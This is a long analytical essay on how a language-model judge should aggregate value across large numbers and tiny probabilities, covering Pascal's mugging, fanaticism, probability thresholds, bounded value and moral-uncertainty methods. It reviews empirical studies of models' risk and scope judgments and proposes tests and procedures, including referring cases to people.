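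Pascal's mugging presents the problem as a swindle. According to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the idea and its name come from a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, rewrote it as a dialogue in which a mugger asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, worth one happy day to Pascal. The mugger claims to have magic powers, and Pascal puts the chance that he will keep any promise, however generous, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10^16). A promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days is therefore worth one day, the same as the wallet. If the mugger promises 100 times as many, the expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal, who maximises expected utility and values every happy day equally, should hand over the wallet.

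Pascal's mistake may be to assign the same probability to every promise, however large. If he halved the probability each time the mugger doubled the offer, a bigger promise would never be worth more in expectation. Shrinking extreme estimates towards a typical value can have a similar effect. But this defence works less well when the large number comes from ordinary evidence. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the mugger cites estimates that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years and that around ten quadrillion people could live in that time. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a trillion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation. The EA Forum entry compares the case for working on such causes to that for voting, which also depends on a small chance of making a large difference.

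### Accepting the gamble

*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for fanaticism, the view that for any certain benefit and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is large enough to make a gamble with that probability the better option. Its main example compares spending $2,000 on bednets that will certainly prevent one death from malaria with spending it on speculative physics research that has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future.

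Most people recoil from funding the physics research, but Wilkinson gives little weight to that reaction because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These errors about probability closely resemble scope errors about quantity. They are a reason to distrust intuitions about a one-in-10^10 chance, but they don't show that multiplying probability by value gives the right answer.

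Wilkinson's positive arguments are meant to show that rejecting fanaticism is worse than accepting it. One starts from scale independence, the principle that multiplying every value in two gambles by the same number should not change which is better. The bounded function violates this principle. It ranks a 90 percent chance of saving two lives above saving one for certain, by about 1.8 to 1. If both numbers of lives are 100 billion times larger, it ranks the certain option higher, because both payoffs are so close to the limit that only the 10 percent risk matters. Wilkinson argues that anyone who rejects fanaticism but keeps scale independence must accept the equally strange result that an arbitrarily small change in probability can matter more than any change in the payoff.

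A defender of bounded value can reply that scale independence assumes the point at issue. If each additional life adds less value than the last, multiplying the number of lives in every outcome by the same factor does not multiply the values by that factor. Wilkinson's argument is therefore most persuasive to someone who already thinks each life adds the same value.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

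Another approach treats probabilities below some threshold as zero. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested it in a letter of 1714, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who recently defended it, named it Nicolausian discounting. With a threshold of one in a billion, a judge ignores the chance of saving 10^15 lives and chooses to save the 1,000.

One of Monton's arguments, as Wilkinson recounts it, is that maximising expected value works well over enough repetitions, but nobody lives long enough to repeat a one-in-10^10 gamble until it succeeds. Wilkinson finds this plausible for choices about one's own life, but replies that how well the world goes depends on the choices of countless people. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always choosing the option with the highest expected value, once they consider each choice as part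 of a long series of decisions.

A model judge may well face a long series of gambles, since developers can run it millions of times. But a million independent gambles, each with a one in 10^10 chance of success, have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing at least one success. Reaching an even chance would take about 7 billion gambles. The long-run argument for multiplying value by probability is therefore much stronger when the probability is 1 percent than when it is one in 10^10.

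Whether an outcome falls below any threshold also depends on how the judge describes it. Suppose an option has a one-in-100-million chance of saving about a million people. If the judge enters this as a single outcome in a structured form, it is above the one-in-a-billion threshold. If the judge splits it into 100 entries for slightly different numbers of survivors, each has a probability of one in 10 billion, and the program drops them all. Similarly, if a chemical gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-2-billion chance of dying, about four will die, but a judge that applies the threshold to each person's risk separately ignores all of these deaths.

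Someone who discounts small probabilities needs a way to tell which ones to ignore. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, illustrates this with lotteries in which every outcome is improbable but intuitively none should be ignored. Cibinel argues that one way of drawing the distinction leads back to fanatical verdicts.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. It orders an option's outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at either end, except to break ties. Splitting an entry then makes no difference, but the threshold is still a sharp cutoff. A chance of creating 10^80 lives that is just below the threshold is no better than an almost identical chance, just above it, of creating one life. The rule also still accepts gambles whose probabilities are barely above the threshold, and those seem no more sensible than the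 ones it rejects.

Nicholas Smith has tried to justify a threshold for ignoring small probabilities by arguing that real decision-makers can't be perfectly precise, so any rule for them must allow a margin of error around a probability of zero. Wilkinson answers that the threshold would then need its own margin of error, which would raise it, and the higher threshold would need one too, until the judge could ignore every outcome.

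### Putting a limit on value

Bounded value avoids these thresholds and fits within expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality.

The limit is hard to justify for lives, however, and it can make a decision depend on people whom the decision doesn't affect. Wilkinson's version of this second objection updates Parfit's point about the ancient Egyptians. The exponential function above avoids the simplest form of the objection, because adding the same number of past lives to every outcome shrinks all the differences in value by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

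A bounded function does not avoid a version of the problem from Beckstead and Thomas, in which the number of unaffected lives is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a distant galaxy contains 500 billion good lives. Option A has a one-in-10^13 chance of creating 500 billion lives here, and can succeed only if that galaxy is empty. Option B creates a trillion times as many lives here if the galaxy is full, so it has a 10 percent chance of success. A judge that applies the bounded function to all the lives in the universe prefers A, even though B is more likely to succeed and would create more lives. This is because when B succeeds, the total value is already so close to the function's limit that more lives add almost nothing.

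The judge could apply the function only to the lives that an option adds. Beckstead and Thomas cite objections to this too. The total would also depend on how the judge divides up the options. Two programmes that each save 10 billion people would be worth 12.6 billion in total, while a single programme that saves all 20 billion would be worth 8.6 billion.

A judge that puts an upper bound on value can also favor policies that are unlikely to help anyone. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost certain that the past was just as good. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the historians are right. Another would benefit only a few people, and only if the good history is a fabrication. If the history is true, total value is already near the bound, so the widespread benefit adds almost nothing. The judge may therefore choose the policy that helps a few people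 in an unlikely case.

### Why every rule has an unwelcome consequence

Beckstead and Thomas show that these difficulties do not depend on particular formulas. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade looks excellent because it multiplies the years by ten and cuts the probability by only 0.1 percent. After 50,000 trades, the person has a chance below one in 10^21 of living another 10^50,000 years, and dies that night.

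There are only three ways to respond:

- Refuse some trade, even though it offers a vastly larger payoff for a slightly lower probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity. Bounded value and tail discounting are both timid.
- Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. They call this recklessness, which is nearly the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- Hold that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity.

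Timidity is hard to defend even when the person who refuses has no enormous payoff to protect. Suppose a machine has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. A modified machine has a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1 percent chance of saving 999, which seems clearly better. Repeating the modification 1,000 times, with ten times as many people saved in the likelier case and one fewer in the other, gives a machine with a 9.9 percent chance of saving 10^1003 people and no chance of saving anyone otherwise. Anyone who prefers the original machine to this one has to reject at least one modification, even though each multiplies the lives saved by ten in one case and saves one fewer person in a case 99 times less likely.

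Recklessness conflicts with another attractive principle, that an option better than every possible result of a gamble is better than the gamble itself. The conflict arises with two separate St. Petersburg games that pay in units of utility. Whatever the first game pays, a reckless player would rather give up the winnings to play the second. The principle therefore implies that the second game is better than the first, but the two are equally good before either coin is tossed.

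Beckstead and Thomas also argue, from a few weak assumptions, that a reckless judge must prefer any nonzero chance of an infinite payoff to any finite benefit. A program that uses linear aggregation would then have trouble comparing two options that each have some chance of an infinite payoff, because both totals would be infinite.

### How 28 language models value the St. Petersburg game

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, asked 28 models to give, as a single dollar figure, the most they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. The models included Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, mostly with reasoning mode off. The team ran each prompt 10 times at temperature 0 and 30 times at temperature 0.7, and used each model's median answer.

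Most models gave low, finite bids, as people do. At temperature 0, 25 of the 28 bids were finite and the median was $20. At 0.7, 26 were finite and the median was $10.

To test whether this caution resembled human caution, the team changed the game in four ways. One version stopped after 20 tosses, which made the expected payoff exactly $21. Another let the model play 100 times at a fixed price with a budget of $10,000, so it could afford at most $100 per play. A third gave the model a fortune of either $100 or $10,000, and the fourth assigned it a job as a crop sorter, a nurse or a computer systems manager.

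Huang and colleagues called a response human-like if it moved in the direction they expected of people without going to an extreme, such as a bid that fell when the game was cut short or rose with income. They called it "computationally rational" if it went straight to a mathematical limit, and "conditionally rational" if it did neither. The table shows the number of computationally rational models, first at temperature 0 and then at 0.7. The last column gives the results when the prompt included an instruction to calculate the game's expected value before bidding.

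| Change to the game | Computationally rational response | Ordinary prompt | Expected value first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops after 20 tosses | Bids exactly $21 | 25 / 26 | 25 / 25 |
| 100 plays | Bids the maximum of $100 | 15 / 13 | 22 / 22 |
| $100 or $10,000 to spend | Bids the whole fortune | 13 / 13 | 18 / 19 |
| Three occupations | Gives an infinite or other extreme bid | 0 / 0 | 2 / 3 |

With the ordinary prompt, only five models responded to wealth in a human-like way, and four to six did so for occupation. Most models' bids did not rise steadily with the job's income.

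"Computationally rational" does not always mean sensible. Someone who paid $100 for each of 100 plays would typically win back only about a tenth of the $10,000. The models' bids for the two versions of the game also reveal an error without any comparison with people. The shortened game never pays more than the original and sometimes pays less, so nobody should offer more for it. But at temperature 0.7, half the models bid about $10 or less for the original and nearly all bid $21 for the shortened version, so many must have offered more for the worse game.

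The human side of the comparison is weaker because Huang and colleagues inferred the expected human responses from earlier research instead of giving people the same prompts, a limitation they acknowledge. A model whose responses differ from the expected ones might still behave as some people would.

Calculating the expected value first had little effect on bids for the original game. The expected value is infinite, and the team had excluded models that couldn't calculate it correctly, but 23 of the remaining 28 still gave finite bids at both temperatures. The median bid fell to $10 at temperature 0 and rose to $20 at 0.7.

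Huang and colleagues conclude that the calculation often made mathematical limits more salient without making behaviour more human-like, and their counts support this. Across the four changes, computationally rational responses rose from 53 to 67 out of 112 at temperature 0, and from 52 to 69 at 0.7. Nearly all of the increase came from repeated play and wealth, since the shortened game left little room for more. The other counts imply that human-like responses went from 17 to between 10 and 16 at 0.7, and from 13 to between 6 and 17 at temperature 0, so any increase at temperature 0 was small.

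Telling the models to imagine being human had a somewhat larger effect. Without the calculation, it raised the number of human-like responses at temperature 0 from 13 to 27 of 112, though most responses stayed in the same category. Three instruction-tuned models often bid less than their base versions, but most responses to the four changes also kept the same label.

### Human caution and idealized judgment

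A developer who wants a judge to track what people would approve of on reflection shouldn't simply aim for human-like bids in the St. Petersburg game, because a low bid doesn't show why someone made it. People can have good reasons to bid low, since extra money matters less to the rich and no casino could pay the trillion-dollar prize for 40 tosses. But people may also bid low because they treat every small probability as zero, which they might reconsider on reflection.

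Only some of these reasons apply to lives, and the diminishing value of money is not one of them. Doubt about whether the prize exists does apply, but a judge should express that doubt by lowering the probability, so that a reader can see and challenge it. A judge that turns down Pascal's mugger because huge numbers barely affect its scores reaches a sensible verdict for a bad reason, and will also undervalue a well-supported programme that helps millions.

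Expected-value calculation can't replace idealized judgment for these gambles either. Philosophers who have thought carefully about them still disagree, so a total of 100,000 expected lives and a refusal to gamble are both weak evidence of whether people would approve of the gamble on reflection.

A prompt's wording can also affect a model's choice even when the model calculates. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models choices between options with equal expected values. In a sports scenario, the models chose the riskiest tactic in 85.6 percent of decisions when their team was behind and 0.8 percent when the scores were level. Whether models calculated expected value was not significantly correlated with how much the wording affected them. When Payne gave two of the models similar choices in purely mathematical form, the pattern disappeared. A correct calculation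 could not have favoured any of these options, so the study mainly shows that wording can affect choices between options of equal expected value.

These disputes matter much less for ordinary decisions. In the typhoid example, the judge weighs a 5 percent chance of protecting 40,000 people. Even if protecting one person counted as a whole life saved, the bounded function with B = 10^10 would change the filter's total of 3,500 by less than 0.01. Discounting probabilities below one in a billion would not change it.

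## Choosing the aggregation rule instead of assuming it

Multiplying by quantity corrects a judge's scores when they neglect numbers, but it also overrides scores that give extra cases less weight for good reason. A developer can try to find out which is happening by asking the judge about what its scores imply, and can keep the explicit calculation without fixing the aggregation rule in advance.

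### Asking about one more case

Suppose a judge's scores for saving lives follow n^0.2. The value added by the last of n lives is roughly the slope of that curve:

V(n) − V(n − 1) ≈ 0.2 × n^(−0.8)

By these scores, saving the millionth life is worth about three millionths as much as saving the first. If each person saved gains 40 healthy years, saving the millionth counts for about one healthy hour. These scores therefore imply that a rescue team that has saved 999,999 people from a flood should let the last one drown if it could instead give a stranger two more healthy hours.

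The test is to tell the judge about this consequence and ask whether it accepts it. If the judge rejects it, that suggests a scope error, especially if its later scores rise more steeply as the number increases. Acceptance suggests a considered view if the judge can give a reason that also predicts its answers in other cases. For example, a judge that gives little value to a tenth blanket because the recipient is already warm should give full value to a blanket for someone who has none.

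Rejection alone is weak evidence, because a model may agree with whoever challenges it. Alexander and Kling say their water-quality survey did not test for this risk, that a question rewards telling the user what they want to hear. A developer can control for it by also challenging the judge in the opposite direction, for example by telling a judge with proportional scores that enough headaches would then be worse than a death. If the judge backs down both times, its answers are little evidence of how it thinks quantity should count.

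A judge can also pass by reciting a principle without applying it. For example, a model can write "Every life has equal value" and go on scoring by n^0.2. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) used seven prompts and found a similar gap in ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which gave correct textbook answers about dignity when asked but nearly always failed to consider human values in scenarios that only implied them. Those systems are now old, but the check is still worth making. Since a model usually starts each conversation afresh, the developer should ask for new scores later in the same conversation, using cases that don't mention the principle.

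### Valuing two groups together

Another test compares the value of saving two groups together to the sum of their separate values. Under n^0.2, saving 500,000 people in one country is worth 13.8, and so is saving 500,000 in another. The sum is 27.6, but the judge's score for saving all one million is 15.8, so the second group adds only about 15 percent of what it is worth alone.

This test resembles the unit-size test, but naming the groups lets the tester change how they are related. Suppose an agency sends two shipments of blankets, either to the same 1,000 households or to different ones. A judge with a considered view should discount the second shipment only when it goes to households that already have blankets. Applying the same discount in both cases suggests a scope error. A judge that rejects separability could defend a discount even for strangers in different countries, but it would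 have to explain why curing one person is worth less when other people recover too.

It would also have to specify where the count starts. If the curve applies to everyone alive, the value of saving n people is (8 billion + n)^0.2 − (8 billion)^0.2. Saving a million people is then worth almost exactly 1,000 times as much as saving a thousand, because the curve is nearly straight over that small a range. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* proves more generally that many non-additive theories converge with additive ones when a choice leaves a large enough background population unaffected. Average utilitarianism, for instance, converges with a view on which each added life counts for its well-being minus a fixed amount. To keep strong compression, the judge would have to restart the count for each outcome it reads about, so its values would depend on how a prompt groups people.

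A model can pass this test by recognising it and adding up its earlier answers. Separate prompts and uneven group sizes, such as 430 and 1,170, make that harder.

The closest published experiment, *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), asked ten frontier models which of two people was morally better. It described each person first by one act (229 acts in total) and then by two (160 combinations). The study used the models' 29,134 choices to compute Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players by wins and losses. Adding the separate ratings of two acts explained 73 percent of the variance in the ratings of people described by both.

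The models' rankings still did not follow the sum of the ratings. Every model ranked a person with one extreme virtue and one minor wrong above a person with two minor virtues, by 35 points on average, although the summed ratings were nearly equal. Under the usual Elo formula, 35 points corresponds to winning about 55 percent of comparisons. This isn't obviously a mistake, because one extreme act may reveal more about someone's character than two ordinary ones. When 25 people answered five questions of this type, they were divided, whereas all ten models favoured the same side.

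The experiment did not vary how many people an act affected, so it doesn't test scope directly, but its method is useful here. Zhang and colleagues note that any rule in which every act counts will fit such data well, so a close fit doesn't establish that the models add. They also ran their whole procedure on an artificial judge that added perfectly. The true slope between summed and combined ratings was 1, but the procedure estimated it at 0.973. The models' slopes averaged 0.862, or 0.889 after correction, so most of the compression came from the models. Someone measuring scope exponents could do the same with an artificial judge that multiplies correctly but rounds its answers and makes random errors.

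### Fitting a curve to several sizes

The developer can also ask the judge to value 1, 10, 100 and so on up to a million cases, then fit a curve to the answers. Each number of cases should get its own prompt, because evaluating them together changes the answers. On log-log axes, a power function is a straight line with slope ρ, while a bounded function starts with a slope of 1 and flattens near its limit.

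The fit should compare several curve shapes. Marks and Vollberg fitted a family of power functions to each simulated participant's ratings and chose among them with a criterion that penalises extra parameters. Mazeika and colleagues used a logarithmic curve throughout, which is a weaker approach, and checking only that larger numbers rank higher is weaker again. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the fitted utilities for Qwen3.5 9B were 2.91 for saving 60 humans, 2.27 for saving two humans and 1.95 for saving 60 orcas. The order for humans is right, but the scale has no true zero, so these figures cannot be used to measure how much more the model values the larger group.

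If a judge's valuations follow the same curve as quantity increases for lives, blankets and copies of a dictionary, that suggests an error, because the reasons for curvature differ between them. A curve that changes with irrelevant context also suggests an error. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that the deployment context in a prompt changed how models ranked countries. It then fit utilities separately in each context for 50 outcomes in six domains, including human lives, animals and money. A developer could likewise fit the scope exponent separately in each context to see whether it changes.

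The curvature a judge endorses should be stable, differ between goods for stated reasons, and match the judge's choices. The last condition is hard to meet. In Marks and Vollberg's experiments, choice models built from language models' own ratings did not reliably explain the language models' choices better than choice models based on the money at stake. A curve that closely fits a judge's ratings may therefore not describe what guides its decisions.

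A model that recognizes the series 1, 10, 100 can pass a scope test by multiplying. Test designers can detect this by including goods whose value doesn't grow in proportion to their quantity. If the judge values 40 copies of a dictionary in one small library at 40 times the value of one copy, it is probably applying a formula without considering what is being valued.

### Stating a rule before seeing the totals

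If the tests don't settle which rule to use, the judge can choose one explicitly. It should state and justify its choice before it has any totals, because otherwise it could pick whichever rule produces the verdict it was already inclined to give. The statement has to be exact enough for a program to apply, so it must specify the formula, where the count starts, and any threshold below which a harm doesn't count against a more serious one.

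The program should apply the rule, because a model's stated trade-offs are a poor guide to its decisions. In the medical experiments by Yamin and colleagues, even showing the models a specific patient before asking for their trade-offs did not reliably make their decisions more consistent with those trade-offs. The share of consistent decisions rose by about 6 percentage points for Llama-4 Scout and fell by about 9 for DeepSeek-R1. A judge's defence of a rule is therefore an argument for people to assess, and only weak evidence of how the judge would score outcomes.

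### Computing under several rules

A program can apply several aggregation rules as easily as one. Suppose three health interventions cost the same. The first saves 100 lives, at 40 healthy years each. The second preserves the sight of 1,000 people, at 5.7 healthy years each, and the third prevents 50 million two-day fevers, at 0.000274 healthy years each. The table compares three rules. Limited aggregation here ignores any benefit that gives a person less than a tenth as many healthy years as the largest benefit does.

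| Rule | Lives | Sight | Fever | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: unit value × n | 4,000 | 5,700 | 13,700 | Fever |
| Square root: unit value × n^0.5 | 400 | 180 | 2 | Lives |
| Limited aggregation | 4,000 | 5,700 | 0 | Sight |

Only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Each rule ranks a different programme first, so a report that gave only the linear totals would hide the assumption that determines the choice. If the third programme prevented 5 million fevers, as in the earlier example, all three rules would rank the sight programme above the fever programme, and a developer choosing between those two would not need to decide which rule is correct.

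The program can also report where the ranking changes. Among rules of the form unit value × n^ρ, saving lives ranks first when ρ is below about 0.85, sight ranks first between about 0.85 and 0.92, and fever ranks first above that. Someone who is confident that ρ is below 0.8 can therefore choose the life-saving programme without knowing the exact exponent, but someone who thinks ρ is close to 1 needs quite a precise estimate of it.

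When plausible rules give different results and the stakes justify the time, the program can refer the case to people. It should decide by a fixed test, such as whether the top option changes from one rule to another. Leaving referral to the judge is risky, because several models in Yamin and colleagues' study almost always deferred in some of the medical domains under the ordinary prompt. The people reviewing the case need to see the totals and the result under each rule. If they saw only the descriptions, they could repeat the scope error the calculation was meant to correct.

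### Returning the verdicts for reconsideration

When the computed verdict conflicts with the judge's direct verdict, either could be wrong. Philosophers have a procedure for conflicts between principles and judgments about cases. John Rawls introduced reflective equilibrium in 1971 as a process of revising both until they fit together. For a model judge it could work as follows:

1. The program shows the judge its direct verdict, the computed verdict and the rule behind it.
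2. The judge revises an input, the rule or its direct verdict, and gives a reason.
3. The program applies any new rule to all earlier cases and reports which verdicts changed.
4. The judge accepts those changes or revises again. If no stable set emerges, the conflict goes to people.

The third step is the most important. A judge that rejects the linear verdict for 50 million fevers might adopt a rule that ignores fevers whenever someone's sight is at stake. If the rule's threshold is a tenth of the largest benefit, it also ignores every benefit just below that threshold, however many people would receive it. The judge has to accept that consequence or find a better rule. Unlike an override of a single total, a revised rule applies to every case.

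*Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (2025) proposes a broader version of reflective equilibrium for language models. The method first filters out judgments made in haste, under pressure or through cognitive error. It then adjusts the remaining judgments and the principles to each other and to relevant background theories. For aggregation, those theories could include the psychology of scope neglect and the arguments about separability.

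However, a judge may defer to the computed total, much as some models in Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas let an explicitly stated consequence decide their answer. A developer can check for this by occasionally returning a total from a rule nobody defends, such as unit value times the square of the number. A judge that revises its verdict to match that total isn't weighing the total against its own verdict.

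### Weighting rules by credence

Someone who can't decide between rules could give each a credence, the probability that it is correct, then weight each option's value under each rule by that credence and add up the results. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) defend this approach in *Moral Uncertainty* under the name "maximise expected choiceworthiness". It treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, so a view counts for more when it is more credible and when the options differ more in value under it.

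The difficulty is that linear aggregation finds ever more at stake as numbers grow. Suppose a developer has only 1 percent credence in linear aggregation and 99 percent in a rule with exponent 0.2, and sets the value of one life to 1 under both. The weighted value of saving n lives is

W(n) = 0.01 × n + 0.99 × n^0.2

| Lives saved | Linear part | Compressed part | Linear share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
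| 10 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 100 | 1 | 2.5 | 29% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3.9 | 72% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 15.7 | 99.8% |

Above about 310 lives, the rule that the developer almost certainly rejects contributes most of the total. The same problem arises with limited aggregation. If linear aggregation counts a headache as a millionth of a life, a million headaches match one death. With 99 percent credence in a rule that ignores the headaches, 100 million headaches still match a death in the weighted sum. Giving linear aggregation low credence raises the number of headaches needed, but a large enough number will still match a death.

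Greaves and Ord (2017), in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, prove a result of this kind for theories about population size. One of their cases adds a person whose life is worth living but below average. On the total view, the addition is always worth that person's well-being. On the average view and on views like Hurka's, the harm shrinks towards zero as the existing population grows. So if the total view has any positive credence, it determines the ranking once the population is large enough. Hurka wanted the opposite pattern, with such additions being good in small populations and bad in large ones. Greaves and Ord find the weighting method very plausible, but they have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject it.

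The result also depends on how values are compared across rules. If the two rules in the table agreed on the value of a million lives instead of one life, the linear part would dominate only above about 310 million lives. Greaves and Ord show that their result holds for any way of comparing theories that doesn't vary with population size. One way to keep linear aggregation from gaining influence through large numbers is to rescale each rule for every decision, so that its best option scores 1 and its worst scores 0. But then a rule under which the options barely differ has as much influence as one under which the difference is catastrophic, and adding an irrelevant option can change the ranking.

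Someone also has to supply the credences. *Accounting for Context* (2026) shows formally that a broad class of methods for pooling moral evaluations from different settings violates even a weak form of the Pareto principle used in Harsanyi's theorem. The paper compares this to Simpson's paradox, where a pattern found in every subgroup reverses in the combined data.

### A parliament of rules

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an alternative that Nick Bostrom first suggested. Each moral theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to one's credence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. A theory doesn't get more delegates when it implies that more is at stake, so large numbers don't give linear aggregation more votes.

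Newberry and Ord encourage compromise by having the delegates negotiate as if each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, which gives even a large bloc a reason to bargain with small ones. The option with the most votes then wins.

Suppose 40 delegates represent linear aggregation, 35 limited aggregation and 25 the square-root rule, and all of them judge a lottery by its expected value. If the money can be divided among the three programmes above, spending 40 percent on fever, 37 percent on sight and 23 percent on saving lives gives a higher total under every rule than a lottery between the three. If only one programme can go ahead, no trade of votes on this decision benefits everyone who takes part. Fever then wins with 40 votes, although 60 delegates rank it last. Under ordinary plurality voting, the square-root delegates would do better to switch to sight, which would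 then win 60 to 40. The result depends on the voting system, and Newberry and Ord acknowledge that there is no consensus on the best one.

A parliament's majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose three rules have equal credence. One ranks the options A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two thirds of the delegates then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. A model judge that compares options in pairs would have no consistent ranking to report. Treating decisions separately can also produce a series of choices that every rule ranks below another available series. Negotiating all the decisions together avoids this but makes the problem too complex to solve.

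### Which procedures have been tried on models

The evidence is thin, and much of it comes from tasks that only resemble the valuation of outcomes.

| Procedure | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| Asking about one more case | Proposal |
| Comparing two groups with their sum | Zhang and colleagues tested two acts by one person, not two groups |
| Fitting a curve | Tested on sums of money by Marks and Vollberg; Mazeika and colleagues assumed a logarithmic curve for lives |
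| Stating a rule in advance | Yamin and colleagues tested stated costs in medical decisions, with poor results |
| Computing under several rules, referral to people | Proposal |
| Reconsideration of both verdicts | Related methods tested for accuracy; a proposal for values |
| Credence weighting and the parliament | Philosophical proposals |

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical treatment of the related methods in the sixth row, which let a model improve its answers without outside feedback. The paper's algorithm picks a question, has the model answer it again with its other current answers in view, replaces the old answer and repeats. Over time this favours sets of answers that predict one another well. Earlier methods of this family matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. In the paper's preliminary experiments, coherence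 measures were a better guide to truthfulness than a model judge's verdicts.

### The circularity objection

All of these procedures rely on judgment, and in most of them the judge that made the scope error helps to choose the rule. If the judge learned to neglect quantity from human writing, the same habit may lead it to rate a compressed rule as reasonable. It could just as well choose linear aggregation, because writers often defend that rule in the texts it learned from.

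Making the judge's answers consistent doesn't solve this. Qiu and colleagues' theory predicts that coherence improves accuracy when the pretrained model already approximates the source of correct answers well. If nearly all of a judge's scores share the same compression, the most coherent set of scores may keep the compression and leave out the few accurate ones.

The best reply is that a judge can choose a rule even if it can't register the difference between a thousand people and a million. It only has to consider whether curing a second person matters as much as curing the first. If it concludes that each additional person counts equally, however many others recover, it can use arithmetic to extend that view to a million. Like the other arguments for adding, this one works best for similar harms to separate people, and it doesn't settle whether enough fevers can outweigh blindness.

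Outside evidence also helps. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* adopts the philosopher Norman Daniels's requirement that background theories have support largely independent of the judgments they are used to assess. The flat forecasts about the Assad regime meet this requirement because they did not involve values. They are evidence against trusting flat responses in general, whatever the right aggregation rule is.

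A stated rule is also easier for people to check than thousands of scores, because they can examine one formula and its consequences at length. People may still share the judge's errors, and no procedure that combines their judgments with the judge's can rule that out. Developers can also test whether the judge's choice of rule is more reliable than its scores by asking for it repeatedly with different wordings, examples and orders of presentation. If the chosen rule changes as easily as the scores did, people should choose the rule themselves.
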